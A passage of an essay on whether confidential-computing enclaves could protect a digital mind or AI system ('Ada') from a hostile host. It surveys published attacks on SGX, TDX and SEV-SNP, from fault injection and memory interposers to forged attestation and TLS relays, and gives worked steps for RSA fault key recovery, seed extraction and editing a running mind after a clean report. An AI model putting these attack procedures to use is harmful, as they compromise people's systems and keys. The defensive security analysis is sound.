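In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) recovered the input and output text of language models on ordinary machines by watching which parts of a table the models used. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Mirsky and colleagues (2026) recovered the output by monitoring the cache while software turned the model's numbers back into words. Neither attack targeted an enclave, but the prompts recovered from Intel TDX show that an enclave does not necessarily hide such patterns. If Ada is an AI system that reasons in text, and her software turns the model's numbers into that text on the main processor, the host might read her private reasoning as well as her answers,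 including things she had decided not to say.

For an emulation, the pattern might resemble a brain scan. The Future of Humanity Institute's figure of 8,000 terabytes for single neurons and their connections comes to more than 20 memory pages for each of a human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons. Many neural simulators save time by reading a neuron's outgoing connections only when it fires. If the emulation's software did this and kept each neuron on separate pages, a record of page faults would show the activity of individual neurons, whereas a hospital scanner averages over hundreds of thousands or more.

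Recording everything would be slow. On 3,500 servers, each would simulate about 25 million neurons. If each neuron fired once a second, and each firing caused one fault that took 10 microseconds to handle, simulating one second of the copy's life would take about four minutes. These assumed figures suggest that a host would do better to watch a small region. The copy would also probably run mainly on GPUs, where the driver inside the virtual machine manages the protected memory and the hypervisor cannot block individual pages. The host would still see the timing and size of encrypted transfers to and from the GPUs.

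The host would also have to work out what the patterns meant. Anyone can look up a language model's vocabulary, but the arrangement of Ada's neurons is unique to her. The host could send the copy pictures or messages and record the pattern each one produced. It might show the copy 20 faces and notice that one of them produced the same pattern as the name of a friend. Even if the copy refused to answer questions about the friend, the matching pattern could reveal that it knew them.

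### Defences for something as large as a mind

The easiest defences to use are those that do not depend on how a program is written. Clearing the L1 cache works equally well for any program, including an emulation, and takes little time because the cache holds only tens of kilobytes. But the processor has to do it every time, and Skyfall succeeded because the processor did not clean up after a failed start, which is an unusual case. Ciphertext hiding also needs no changes to the protected program. AMD says in *SNPeek* (2026), its response to a toolkit for measuring leaks from SEV-SNP, that Zen 5 processors offer this feature and another that keeps the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's performance counters. Neither feature stops the host from observing page faults.

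Hiding access patterns requires constant-time code, which is practical for a cryptographic routine of a few hundred lines. Today's AI systems are easier to protect this way than you might expect from their size, because in the simplest designs the model reads all its weights in the same order for every word. The exceptions are mostly small, such as the tokenizer. Hornetz and colleagues replaced the tokenizer's table for Llama 3.2 with one whose access pattern is the same for every input. The new table covers the full vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, and the slowdown was acceptable because most of the time still goes into running the model. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each word to a few specialised parts, would be harder to protect because the choice of parts depends on the word.

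An emulation that skipped silent neurons would instead have to read every connection at every step. A server with eight current GPUs can read its 2.3 terabytes of memory in roughly 36 milliseconds. At 1,000 steps per simulated second, running in real time would require reading all of it every millisecond, so the emulation would run at about a thirty-sixth of normal speed. Ada might accept that slowdown to protect a secret she cared about, but probably not for her whole life while her friends run at full speed.

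Oblivious RAM offers a more general solution. It moves data around after each access and surrounds the real access with decoys, so that an observer cannot tell which item the program used. In a common version called Path ORAM, the data sits in a tree, and each access reads and rewrites one whole path from the root to the bottom. To use one page from a petabyte divided into 4,096-byte pages, with four pages at each point in the tree, the program would read about 150 pages and write as many back. *Obelix* (2025) combines oblivious RAM with a method for cutting programs into uniform blocks, so that an attacker also cannot easily tell which block is running. It can do this automatically, which would matter for software as irregular as a mind, but the protected programs run considerably slower.

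A monitor inside the virtual machine could also watch for signs of an attack and pause the copy before the host had recorded much. Hornetz and colleagues note that their method causes unusually many page faults and cache misses, which such a monitor could detect. Monitoring would give a key less protection, since a flaw that leaks 10 kilobytes a second would expose all 32 bytes in about three milliseconds. Constant-time code would not protect the key either, because it hides only which memory addresses a program accesses, and Foreshadow and Skyfall read the data itself.

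## Attacks that change what an enclave does

A host that can write to Ada's copy could change what she believes or wants, beyond the secrets it could learn by reading the copy. Her third premise rules this out by assuming that the host cannot alter the copy. The premise holds only while every change to the copy's state comes from its own program *C*. A host can violate this condition by making the processor carry out *C* incorrectly or by replacing part of the state. Researchers have done both to enclaves running ordinary server software.

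### Too little voltage

In December 2019 Murdock, Oswald and colleagues published Plundervolt, an attack on the consumer version of SGX. Intel's processors let the operating system adjust their voltage, mainly to save power and reduce heat. Signals move through the circuits more slowly at a lower voltage, and if the voltage is low enough, the processor uses a result before the circuit has finished producing it. The team found voltages at which the computer kept running but a multiplication inside an enclave occasionally came out wrong, usually by a few bits.

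SGX's memory protection did not help, because the error arose inside the processor, where data is unencrypted. The processor encrypted the wrong product and stored it with a valid authentication code, so it passed every check when the enclave read it back.

A single wrong result can expose a secret key. In RSA, a common signature scheme, the public key includes a number *N* that is the product of two secret primes, *p* and *q*. Many programs save time by calculating a signature separately modulo *p* and modulo *q* and then combining the results. Suppose *p* = 5 and *q* = 11, so *N* = 55, and the program signs the message 2 with a public exponent of 3. The correct signature is 18, because 18³ = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 55. If a fault spoils only the calculation modulo 5, the program might produce 29 instead:

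29³ − 2 = 24,387 = 11 × 2,217

The faulty signature is still correct modulo 11, so the result shares the factor 11 with *N*. Finding a shared factor is quick even for numbers hundreds of digits long, so the host learns both primes.

Murdock and colleagues recovered an RSA key from an enclave in this way, and an AES key by comparing correct and faulty encryptions. They also corrupted memory by causing wrong multiplications. A program finds an item in a list by multiplying the item's position by the size of each item, so a wrong product can send the program to the wrong address. In some cases the enclave then wrote its data to ordinary memory, where the host could read it.

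The attack required control of the operating system but no physical access. It affected Intel's sixth- to tenth-generation Core processors and some related Xeon models. Intel released microcode and firmware that lock the voltage control. The attestation evidence shows whether the lock is on, so a verifier can refuse a machine without it. A later attack, VoltPillager, produced similar faults by connecting a cheap circuit to the wires that set the voltage. The lock doesn't prevent this attack, and Intel considers such hardware attacks outside SGX's threat model.

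### Memory that returns old or misplaced data

A processor writes new values to its cache first and copies them to memory later. CacheWarp, a 2023 attack on SEV-SNP and its predecessor SEV-ES, exploited an instruction that empties the cache without copying the changes. The hypervisor interrupted a virtual machine at a chosen moment and discarded its latest writes, so the virtual machine resumed with the older values still in memory. Those values decrypted normally because the virtual machine had written them itself.

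An old value can be more useful to an attacker than it sounds. Suppose a login program uses 0 for "accepted" and 1 for "refused", and the memory it uses happens to hold 0 at the start (a simplified example):

```
Before the check:           result = 0
Wrong password, so write:   result = 1
Host discards the write:    result = 0
Program reads the result:   accepted
```

CacheWarp showed that an attacker who controls only the hypervisor can log in to a virtual machine without its password and give an ordinary user administrator powers. The same attack recovered an RSA key by making a signature go wrong, much as in the example with 5 and 11. AMD issued a microcode fix for its Zen 3 processors, the first with SEV-SNP, but not for older ones, because their versions of SEV were not designed to protect memory integrity.

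In 2026, *StackWarp* described a related attack in which a host could use a second thread on the same processor core to shift a virtual machine's stack pointer, the register that tracks where a program keeps its temporary data. The attack worked on newer processors, even fully patched Zen 5 ones, and again let the attacker steal an RSA key, log in without a password and gain administrator's powers. It depends on running two threads per core, so Ada could look for a server with that feature off.

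Both attacks work through the processor, but a host with access to the memory modules can also attack through them. Each module has a small chip that stores its size, and in 2024 the BadRAM attack changed that record so that the module appeared larger than it was. Two addresses then referred to the same memory cells, and the host used the one that the processor did not guard.

Wilke explains in a 2025 dissertation that such aliasing restored the write access that SEV-SNP had taken away from the host's software and made it possible to forge attestation reports. The attack failed against SGX and TDX because they check for duplicate addresses at start-up. The equipment for BadRAM cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. An attacker normally needed brief access to the module, though some modules left the chip unlocked, so software could change it. AMD responded by adding the start-up check that its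 attestation reports now mention.

Battering RAM (2025) evades start-up checks for duplicate memory addresses by creating the duplicates after the checks have run. It uses an interposer for DDR4, an older generation of memory modules, that behaves normally while the server starts. The attacker then flips a switch, and the interposer redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls. SecurityWeek reported that the researchers built the interposer for $50.

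The encryption keys determined what the attacker could write. Server SGX encrypts all enclaves' memory with one key, so the attacker could encrypt a chosen value using their own enclave, then put the ciphertext into the victim's memory at the matching address. SEV-SNP prevents this by giving each virtual machine a separate key, so the researchers attacked the launch instead. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, the researchers recorded the encrypted measurement of a legitimate virtual machine and replayed it while a malicious one was starting. AMD's Secure Processor then attested the malicious machine as legitimate.

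According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), Battering RAM affects only third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4. AMD says in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it plans no mitigation. Both companies place the attack outside their threat models.

### DDRop

DDR5, the memory in current servers, has a redesigned command format that makes Battering RAM's redirection impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer that makes the memory drop writes instead. It causes the memory module to reject a write command and blocks the signal that would report the error. The processor treats the write as complete, but the old ciphertext stays in place and still decrypts without an error, because neither Intel's nor AMD's server design checks freshness.

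The parts cost $159 per set in a batch of ten, excluding research and assembly. The attacker needs control of the host's software and one visit to the machine to fit the interposer, which takes minutes. After that, the attack runs entirely in software. Earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic, and they had to slow the memory down. This one runs at full speed. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that this was the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

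The attack on TDX targeted page tables, which record where each virtual machine's memory is. The TDX Module keeps them encrypted and prepares each new one by filling it with empty entries. De Meulemeester and colleagues dropped those writes, so the new table kept data they had previously left in the same memory. This worked every time, and it let the attacker's virtual machine reach any physical address in the server, including the memory of other virtual machines.

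Reaching a victim's memory did not give the researchers full control over its contents. The processor encrypted what they wrote with the attacker's key, and the victim's key turned it into noise. But noise was enough to attack a single bit. TDX stores a flag that says whether the host may debug a virtual machine, and random data has an even chance of setting it. If attempts are independent, the chance of success after *n* of them is

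1 − (1/2)<sup>n</sup>

which is 87.5 percent after three attempts and over 99 percent after seven. Once the flag was set, the hypervisor copied the victim's memory in readable form through Intel's own debugging interface. The researchers then put back the original ciphertext. The victim kept running, and its attestation status was the same as before.

The attacks on the victim all worked in TDX's default mode, logical integrity, which relies on the ownership bits. In the optional mode, cryptographic integrity, the authentication code on each line of memory would expose data written with another virtual machine's key. Even in that mode, De Meulemeester and colleagues could overwrite the launch measurement of a virtual machine they had started themselves. On AMD servers, they showed that dropped writes could interfere with a protected virtual machine, but they demonstrated the debug-flag and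 forged-measurement attacks only on TDX.

The researchers told Intel and AMD before publishing. Both companies had already declined to defend against comparable attacks. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigation for a device that reads traffic on the DDR5 memory bus, and the threat model for Intel's TDX excludes physical rollback. Ada can ask for a server that uses cryptographic integrity, which would at least stop the published method of turning on debugging.

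### A guard table that nobody set up

AMD's Reverse Map Table records who owns each page of memory. Some of its entries cover the pages that hold the table itself and stop the hypervisor from writing to them. The AMD Secure Processor fills in those entries at start-up, and something else must keep the hypervisor out until it has finished. Since 2025, researchers at ETH Zurich have found several ways to interfere during this interval.

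*RMPocalypse* describes the first. While the Secure Processor sets up the table, a temporary barrier blocks access to that region of memory. The barrier is at the memory controller, beyond the caches, so the hypervisor could still put a write to the region in a cache, and the write could later reach the table. One eight-byte write was enough, because corrupting a single suitable entry let the hypervisor change others. The researchers turned on debugging, read and wrote a virtual machine's memory, inserted code, restored old register values and faked attestation.

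The attack required control of the hypervisor but no physical access, and The Hacker News (2025) reported a 100 percent success rate. The researchers tested Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. SecurityWeek reported that AMD listed its EPYC and EPYC Embedded processors as affected and sent patches to server makers, who had to turn them into updates for their customers.

Fabricked (2026) diverted the Secure Processor's writes instead of attacking the barrier. The parts of an AMD processor exchange data over an internal network called Infinity Fabric. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that the BIOS, the firmware that starts the main processor, helps to configure this network. This was reasonable when customers trusted the BIOS, but under SEV-SNP the BIOS is controlled by the host, who may be the attacker. The researchers changed the routes so that writes meant for the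 table never arrived, yet the Secure Processor still reported a successful start.

According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers then switched a virtual machine to debug mode after it had passed attestation, and the machine did not detect the change. They also forged attestation reports for a malicious virtual machine. They needed control of the BIOS and the hypervisor. They confirmed the attack on Zen 5, and AMD's advisory lists firmware updates for earlier generations as well.

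*Mior* (2026) presents a separate flaw with much the same result. According to the paper, the Secure Processor probably reads values back to check that they arrived, so losing the writes would not be enough. The attack therefore routed the writes to the memory of a graphics card under the attacker's control, which returned the expected values when read. Start-up finished without errors, but part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table itself, was still blank.

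The hypervisor could then change the protections arbitrarily. In one test, the researchers turned on debugging for a virtual machine configured to forbid it, then used the Secure Processor's debug commands to read and write its memory. The Hacker News reports that this succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, whose attestation reports then described the harmless software. Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding on.

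An attacker using Mior must control the hypervisor, the BIOS and a device such as a graphics card, which the host of a large mind would own anyway. The researchers tested one Zen 5 processor, the EPYC 9135. They consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but could not change the BIOS on those machines. AMD's corrected SEV firmware is dated August 12, 2026. The company planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December and to release fixes for embedded processors later.

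Ada has some protection against a server with old, unrepaired firmware. The published versions of RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior can corrupt the table without stealing the key that signs reports, so the firmware version in the report should still be correct even if the measurement is false. Once a repair is public, Ada can exclude unrepaired servers by requiring the repaired version or later. The ETH Zurich group has already found two more attacks on the same internal network, called BreakFAST and Staleus, so the current version may need repair too.

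### Damage, old values and chosen edits

For a digital mind, it matters a great deal whether the host can only damage the copy, return parts of it to an earlier state, or write whatever it wants. Engineers protecting a hospital's database rarely need to make these distinctions, because any unauthorised change is a failure.

| Attack | Access needed | Change a host could make | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
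| Plundervolt | operating system | random errors in calculations | voltage lock, shown in attestation |
| CacheWarp | hypervisor | undo recent writes | microcode for Zen 3 |
| BadRAM | memory module, briefly | restore old ciphertext | start-up check, shown in attestation |
| Battering RAM | memory slot, briefly | write chosen values on server SGX; restore old ciphertext on SEV-SNP | no fix planned by AMD |
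| DDRop | memory slot, briefly, plus host software | drop writes; on TDX, add noise and turn on debugging | cryptographic integrity stops part of it on TDX |
| RMPocalypse | hypervisor | write chosen values | firmware update |
| Fabricked | hypervisor and BIOS | write chosen values | firmware update |
| Mior | hypervisor, BIOS and a device such as a graphics card | write chosen values | firmware update |

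Random damage can be trivial or disastrous, depending on which bits it changes. Many AI systems store each weight in 16 bits. Eight of these give the number's size as a power of two, and seven give its finer digits. If a weight is 0.5, flipping its last bit changes it to about 0.504, which would probably make no difference. Flipping the highest bit of the power changes it to about 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>, and one such weight could make the whole system produce nonsense. An emulation would have similar weak points in the numbers that represent its connections.

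Plundervolt's errors would be momentary unless the copy stored the result, as it would when learning, but noise written through DDRop would stay in memory. The encryption works on blocks of 16 bytes, so changing any part of a block would scramble all eight 16-bit weights in it. A host could injure the copy this way, or threaten to, but it could not choose the new values. If it could also restore the copy's earlier states, it might get around this limit by causing random damage repeatedly until it liked the result.

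Restoring old values gives the host more control. It could return one part of the copy's memory to last month's contents while the rest carried on, though it could not invent a belief for the copy. If it knew which pages held new memories, it might prevent the copy from forming any by discarding each update. The copy would have no gap to notice because the memories would never have been there. This is an inference from experiments on small pieces of data, and keeping a whole region of a working mind out of date without crashing it might be much harder than bypassing one password check.

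Login programs also show how an old value can let an attacker make an edit of their choice. CacheWarp and StackWarp gave the attacker an administrator's powers inside the virtual machine, and an administrator can generally change any file or program there. Ada can remove the login program, since nobody needs to log in to her copy. But she cannot remove every yes-or-no decision, because the virtual home around her mind would constantly decide whether to admit a message or approve a repair. An old "yes" in the right place might be enough to let the host in.

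A host can avoid these difficulties by using debug mode. On an AMD server with a corrupted table, the host names an address and supplies the new contents, and the Secure Processor encrypts them with the copy's own key. Mior's tests included such writes. With DDRop, the researchers only copied the victim's memory out, but Intel's debugging interface also has a write command, so a host could probably edit a TDX machine's memory in the same way. Battering RAM allows chosen edits on server SGX, which is less likely to hold a whole mind.

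An AI system or emulation that ran mainly on GPUs would keep most of its state out of reach of the interposers, but debug mode would still expose it, because the virtual machine on the main processor controls the GPU. A host that could read and write that virtual machine could probably take its keys and send the GPU new weights, or alter the driver to do so. Nobody has published such a combined attack on a digital mind or a large AI model.

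### Editing a mind after a clean report

Suppose the host wants to edit Ada's copy and owns an AMD server that is vulnerable to Fabricked. It could go about it in this order:

1. The host restarts the server with altered routes, so the Reverse Map Table is never properly set up.
2. It starts Ada's loader, unmodified, with debug mode off.
3. The Secure Processor signs a report. The measurement is correct, and so is everything else in it.
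4. Ada checks the report and sends *K*, and the copy starts.
5. The host turns on debug mode and edits the copy.

Ada read the report correctly. Every statement in it was true when the Secure Processor signed it, but none covered the condition of the table. Of the published attacks, RMPocalypse, Fabricked and Mior show most clearly how a host could make chosen changes to a running mind after a clean report. DDRop comes close on TDX in its default mode. BadRAM, Battering RAM and CacheWarp also work on a machine that has passed its checks, but on SEV-SNP they mostly limit the attacker to supplying old or misplaced data, unless the attacker can build a stronger attack from them.

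The host has to corrupt the table while SEV-SNP is starting, before any protected virtual machine is running. It also has to fit an interposer beforehand, because removing a memory module from a running server would normally crash it. A host that was honest when the copy arrived, but turned hostile or sold the company a year later, could therefore not use these methods without stopping the copy. If only a trustee can unlock the copy's saved state, the host would then need a new attestation and the trustee's approval to start it again. The trustee should examine the server closely after an unexplained restart, and perhaps move the copy elsewhere. CacheWarp needed no such preparation, so this defence does not work against every attack.

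Hourly checks would give Ada only limited assurance. AMD's reports show whether debugging is allowed, so a check might catch a host that left it on. But a host could turn debugging on just after one check, make its edit and turn it off before the next. De Meulemeester and colleagues did essentially this on TDX when they restored the original ciphertext.

The copy's own software could try to detect the change by repeating important calculations and comparing the results, which would expose most random faults but make the copy run more slowly. It could also give stored data version numbers and authentication codes, as consumer SGX's tree does, to detect old or scrambled pages. These measures would help against Plundervolt, CacheWarp or the noise from DDRop. They would be much weaker against debug mode, because the host could edit the checking program along with the data, or change the stored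 answer to "no fault found".

A comparison from outside would be harder to defeat. Two servers belonging to different hosts could run the same copy in step, with identical inputs and rounding, and a trustee could compare their hashes every minute. If one host edited its copy, the hashes would differ. But the second server would hold another mind, which is the duplication Ada wants to prevent, and the trustee could not tell from a mismatch alone which copy was still unmodified.

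## Valid reports from the wrong machine

Ada's fourth premise is that the attestation report comes from the machine that will hold the copy. But a report is a small file that anyone can forward, and it contains nothing about the building the server is in or who has opened its case. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (Rezabek, Passerat-Palmbach and colleagues, 2025) points out that attestation verifies that a connection ends in an enclave on an authentic platform, but gives no details of that platform's surroundings.

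To link the report to a machine, Ada assumes that only the chip has the key that signed the report, and that whatever she sends next will reach the enclave the report describes. Researchers have shown that either assumption can be false even when every check succeeds.

### One stolen key

Suppose a thief has the attestation key of one genuine chip and an ordinary computer with no enclave. When Ada sends her nonce *n*, the thief generates a key pair and computes *d* = H(*n*, *pk*<sub>T</sub>). The thief puts *d* in a report with the measurement Ada expects, a recent firmware version and debug mode marked off, and signs it with the stolen key. Ada finds nothing wrong, because the nonce is new and the signature matches the maker's certificate. She encrypts *K* with *pk*<sub>T</sub>, and the thief recovers *K* and uses it to decrypt her whole mind.

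A stolen attestation key works from anywhere, and the thief can use it against any number of minds. By contrast, most attacks that read or alter an enclave have to take place on the server that holds it.

Foreshadow, the 2018 cache attack, had already extracted such keys. In 2020 Stephan van Schaik, Andrew Kwong, Daniel Genkin and Yuval Yarom used another leak through speculative execution, in an attack called SGAxe, to recover attestation keys from computers that had Intel's fixes for Foreshadow and that Intel's attestation service still trusted. Intel again released microcode and replaced the keys.

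WireTap, an attack that researchers published in September 2025, takes the key from the wires between processor and memory instead, so a microcode update can't fix it. It targeted the server version of SGX on machines with DDR4 memory. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an undated post by an employee of a blockchain company that uses enclaves, the equipment cost less than $1,000 and the attack took less than 45 minutes. The researchers then used a forged report to join the test version of a blockchain called Secret Network, and the network sent them the secret that all its members share.

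### TEE.fail

Four weeks later, the same approach worked on the newer DDR5 memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer that a hobbyist could build for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. An earlier study had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000. The team's equipment could monitor only one of the server's memory channels, so they changed the operating system to place the data they wanted on that channel. They also emptied the caches so that the data would cross the memory bus.

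The attack works because the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, which is also how Ada's "yes" and "no" were exposed. To sign something, Intel's software builds a small table of numbers and, for every few bits of the secret key, copies one entry into its working memory. Chuang and colleagues compiled a dictionary of the ciphertexts for the possible entries and used it to identify each entry the enclave copied. They could recover the key from a single signing operation.

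The researchers extracted Intel's provisioning certification key, which vouches for a server's attestation keys. With it they could approve their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on a computer without protection. The server was fully up to date and received the highest status from Intel's checking procedure, so Ada could not have avoided the attack by demanding newer firmware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that the attack took about 15 minutes and that Intel's software accepted a forged report even though its measurements were nonsense. Intel says the research extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6.

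Chuang and colleagues defeated Nvidia's attestation without breaking into a GPU. A tenant learns about the GPU through a confidential virtual machine on the main processor. Once the researchers could fake that virtual machine, they obtained a genuine attestation from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer and presented it as their own. Their applications then passed Nvidia's attestation while running without enclave protection. If Ada were an AI system, she could receive valid evidence of a protected GPU, send her weights, and end up on an unprotected one.

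AMD's attestation keys are safer from this attack because the Secure Processor signs with them outside main memory. However, the team recovered a signing key from OpenSSL inside a confidential virtual machine on a Zen 5 server, despite ciphertext hiding and constant-time code. Ada's loader keeps its secret key *sk*<sub>E</sub> in the same kind of memory. A host with an interposer might therefore recover *sk*<sub>E</sub> and decrypt the message that carries *K*, though nobody has tested this on such a loader.

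In its attack on Secret Network, the team took one member's private key directly from its enclave and used it to obtain the master key for the whole network. Copies that protect one another could be exposed in the same way. If Ada's copies on different servers all held one shared key, that key would be only as safe as the least protected server.

### BadFuse

AMD's versioned keys were meant to limit the damage when someone broke into old firmware. Every version's key is derived from the same root seed, so this protection worked only while the seed stayed secret. In May 2026, Shen and Qin's method for extracting the seed from Milan processors, the first with SEV-SNP, became public.

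They began with a flaw in how Milan decrypts its firmware, which AMD had disclosed in 2021 with few details. The start-up code checks AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware but doesn't check the decrypted result. Shen and Qin used this to run their own code on the Secure Processor, an attack they call MilanLaunchy. AMD cannot change the start-up code, which is fixed in the silicon, and the owner can always reinstall the old firmware. AMD had therefore raised the version number, so that code run through this flaw would get only the oldest seed. Shen and Qin agree that this repair was sound as long as nobody could work out the root from the oldest seed.

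The root seed is stored in fuses, tiny links in the chip that hold one bit each. Burning a fuse permanently changes its bit from 0 to 1. The start-up code blocks other firmware from reading these fuses, but Shen and Qin found that nothing stopped that firmware from burning them. Their attack, BadFuse, can use the fuses in either of two ways.

One method burns the attacker's own public key into the chip, which then accepts firmware that the attacker has signed. If that firmware carries the highest possible version number, 255, the chip hands it the root seed. The other method recovers the seed one bit at a time. The attacker burns a fuse, restarts the machine and checks whether the chip's derived key has changed. For a seed of only four bits, the results might look like this:

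```
Fuse burnt:      1st      2nd      3rd      4th
Derived key:     same     changed  same     same
Original bit:    1        0        1        1
```

Burning a fuse that already holds a 1 has no effect, so if the key doesn't change, the bit was a 1. After the attacker has tested all 256 bits of the real seed, every fuse holds a 1 and the chip has lost its seed, but the attacker has the original, and AMD's certificates still match it. Milan has a checksum that would have caught the damage, but it was switched off.

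With the root seed, the attacker can sign reports for any firmware version, including ones AMD has not released. A team led by Robert Buhren extracted such seeds in 2021 by disturbing the chip's voltage, which required opening the server. BadFuse needs only software, so an administrator could carry out the attack without entering the machine room.

Shen and Qin reported BadFuse to AMD in April 2026. AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need for action, because the attacker first has to exploit MilanLaunchy, which relies on a flaw already disclosed. This is a weak answer, because AMD introduced versioned keys to keep reports trustworthy after someone had broken into old firmware. Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check the decrypted firmware, which blocks MilanLaunchy. But Shen and Qin tested BadFuse only on Milan, so it's unclear whether the newer chips protect their fuses.

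### A genuine report from somewhere else

A thief without an attestation key may still be able to use another machine's report. Many enclave services send their reports over TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, while the two sides are first agreeing on keys. Engineers call this attested TLS.

Suppose the thief rents an enclave from a reputable cloud company and starts Ada's loader in it. The loader contains no secrets, so anyone who has the file can do this. The thief also controls the network near the server Ada has chosen:

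1. Ada opens a connection to her new host. The thief answers instead, and the two agree on an encryption key.
2. Ada sends her nonce, and the thief forwards it to the rented enclave.
3. The enclave returns a genuine report that contains the nonce, and the thief passes it to Ada.
4. All of Ada's checks succeed. She sends *K* through the encrypted connection, and the thief reads it.

This is a relay attack. It works in this form if the report covers only the nonce, because nothing in the report ties it to Ada's connection. Sakurai notes that stronger designs also include the server's certificate, so the thief would need the matching secret key too.

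In *Intra-handshake Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar (2026) analyzed seven ways to tie a report to a TLS connection during the opening exchange. Sardar used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks, and found that all seven allowed relays. Working with Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet, Sardar had told an affected company about the flaw in October 2025. The flaw received the identifier CVE-2026-33697 in March 2026, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

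A small calculation shows what a better design has to do. In TLS, each side picks a private number and sends the other a value calculated from it. Each then combines the value it receives with its own number, and both arrive at the same secret. Suppose the value sent is 5<sup>*x*</sup> mod 23, the remainder when 5<sup>*x*</sup> is divided by 23. Ada picks 6, the thief 3 and the enclave 15:

| Connection | Values exchanged | Shared secret |
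|---|---|---|
| Ada and the thief | 8 and 10 | 6 |
| The thief and the enclave | 10 and 19 | 5 |

Ada calculates 10<sup>6</sup> mod 23 and the thief calculates 8<sup>3</sup> mod 23, and both get 6. The enclave calculates 10<sup>15</sup> mod 23 and gets 5. If the enclave put a hash of its secret, 5, in the report, Ada would see that it did not match the hash of her secret, 6, and would stop.

Real TLS derives several keys in turn from the shared secret. Sardar checked whether each design tied the report to the shared secret, to the key that encrypts the opening exchange, and to the key that encrypts the data sent afterwards, which in Ada's case would include *K*. Four of the seven designs tied the report to none of these, and three tied it only to the shared secret. Sardar's own proposal tied it to the key for the opening exchange. A report sent during that exchange cannot contain the key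 for later data, because that key depends on all the messages before it, including the report. Sardar therefore recommends sending the report after the exchange.

Some affected systems already process private data with AI. Cocos AI's *TLS and TEEs* lists the company's own product, Meta's Private Processing, Contrast from Edgeless Systems, and a demonstration by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. Sardar adds two software libraries from the company Privasys. In July 2026 the consortium archived its demonstration, and a draft internet standard with the same flaw was withdrawn by its writers.

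Sardar stresses that the attack does not require physical access. Sakurai argues that if the report covers the server's certificate, the attacker must first steal a secret key from the enclave or the chip, which takes a physical attack. But Sakurai's argument depends on excluding unknown processor flaws, on the grounds that they would break the enclave anyway. Ada has little reason to accept that exclusion, because Foreshadow and SGAxe both extracted attestation keys using only software.

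Sardar also compares severity scores (5.3 for BadRAM and 5.9 for Fabricked) and concludes that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. But the scores are a poor guide to Ada's risks, because the chip makers exclude physical attacks and so WireTap and TEE.fail have no scores.

### Sending the key to the enclave itself

The trade magazine SC Magazine UK reported this research under the headline *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw*. Van Lare replied that the researchers had broken a particular way of building a protocol, and that neither the hardware nor remote attestation was at fault. Van Lare's remedy is to attest the enclave first and then send secrets only to a key that the enclave holds.

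Ada's procedure already does this. Her report covers *pk*<sub>E</sub>, and she encrypts *K* with *pk*<sub>E</sub> instead of relying on the connection to protect it. A thief in the middle can forward or discard the encrypted message, but cannot read it. This protects *K* against the relay attack as long as *sk*<sub>E</sub> stays inside the enclave.

A service that holds conversations over a long period needs a similar tie for every connection. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes that the enclave attest the origin of the value it contributes to the current connection, while an ordinary certificate separately establishes whose service it is. A key stolen from one connection would then be less useful in later ones.

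The separate certificate addresses another problem, diversion, in which the connection ends in a genuine enclave running the right software on the wrong server. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, examined Intel's RA-TLS protocol and a draft standard. Both replaced the server's usual certificate with attestation evidence, so the client could tell what software was running but no longer whose server it was. In slides from a standards meeting, Sardar (2025) distinguishes diversion within a data centre from diversion to a different one.

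For many services, two servers with identical software and equally sound enclaves are interchangeable. Ada chose hers to be near her friends, so she would care which one she used even if both were safe. The difference matters far more if the other server is in a thief's garage with an interposer in its memory slot. Encrypting *K* with *pk*<sub>E</sub> doesn't help her, because *pk*<sub>E</sub> belongs to the enclave in the garage. She needs evidence about the particular machine and who has access to it.

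### Where updates and revocation stop working

Chipmakers have two standard responses to a stolen key. They can release a firmware update that moves legitimate machines to new keys, after which customers can refuse the old ones. They can also add the key's certificate to a public list of revoked certificates. Together, these measures worked reasonably well against Foreshadow and SGAxe, because Intel could fix the leak and issue keys that the attacker had not seen.

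The update doesn't stop a thief with an interposer, who can install the new firmware, receive the new key and read it from the memory bus again. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel considers it impossible to change the memory encryption through microcode, and they expect the attack to remain practical for the foreseeable future.

BadFuse defeats it in another way, because the thief can use the root seed to calculate the key for whatever minimum version Ada sets. Shen and Qin suggest write-protecting the fuses, requiring checksums, and removing the option to install a custom public key. These changes would help future chips. They also suggest deriving the key from the firmware's actual contents instead of just its version number. This would stop malicious firmware from obtaining a genuine key, but newer firmware could no longer sign with an older key.

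AMD could revoke one Milan chip's certificates for every version, but it would first have to know that someone had stolen the chip's seed, and a thief who wants to capture minds has good reason to hide the theft. Ada's safest response is to refuse the whole generation, though this would also exclude many honest hosts. She can do this because AMD's certificates identify the product line, and the thief cannot change them. She can't do the same for Intel without giving up TDX, because TEE.fail affects all the recent generations that offer it.

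### Proving who holds the machine

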